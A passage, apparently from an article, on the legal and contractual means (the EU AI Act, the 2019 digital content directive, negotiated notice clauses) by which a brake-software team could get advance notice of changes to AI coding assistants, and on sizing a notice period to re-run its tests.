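The law gives the brake team little right to advance notice. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to "downstream providers", the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. If the brake team uses Copilot or Cursor, the downstream provider is GitHub or the maker of Cursor. The team only uses the finished product, so it can't demand the documents. It would probably count as a downstream provider if it built its own assistant on a model's API and put it into service under the company's name.

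Even then, the protection is limited, because the Act requires developers to keep the documentation current but sets no notice period for a change. The documentation describes the model, so a vendor can alter its product's system prompt or default effort without updating the documentation. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

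Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a trader must give reasonable notice of a change that puts a consumer at more than a minor disadvantage, and the consumer may cancel. A hobbyist who pays for a coding assistant may have a right that a brake manufacturer lacks, because the directive doesn't cover business customers.

Businesses have to get notice of changes through their contracts. Standard terms for online services usually let the provider change the service, so the team would have to negotiate for notice. A useful clause would cover everything behind the product name and require advance notice of planned changes and a dated log entry for urgent repairs. If the team buys from a vendor that uses another company's model, the vendor needs the same notice from that company to be able to pass it on.

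The notice period should be long enough to repeat the tests. At 20 trial tasks a night, 300 runs take 15 nights, and examining the results might take another week, so the team needs both versions to be available for about three weeks. Among the redirects Google announced in its release notes, one came with 21 days' warning, which would have been just about enough, and another with 11 days, which would have been too short. A small customer may not get a notice clause, but it can still refuse to merge the assistant's code into the brake directory until the new version has passed its tests.
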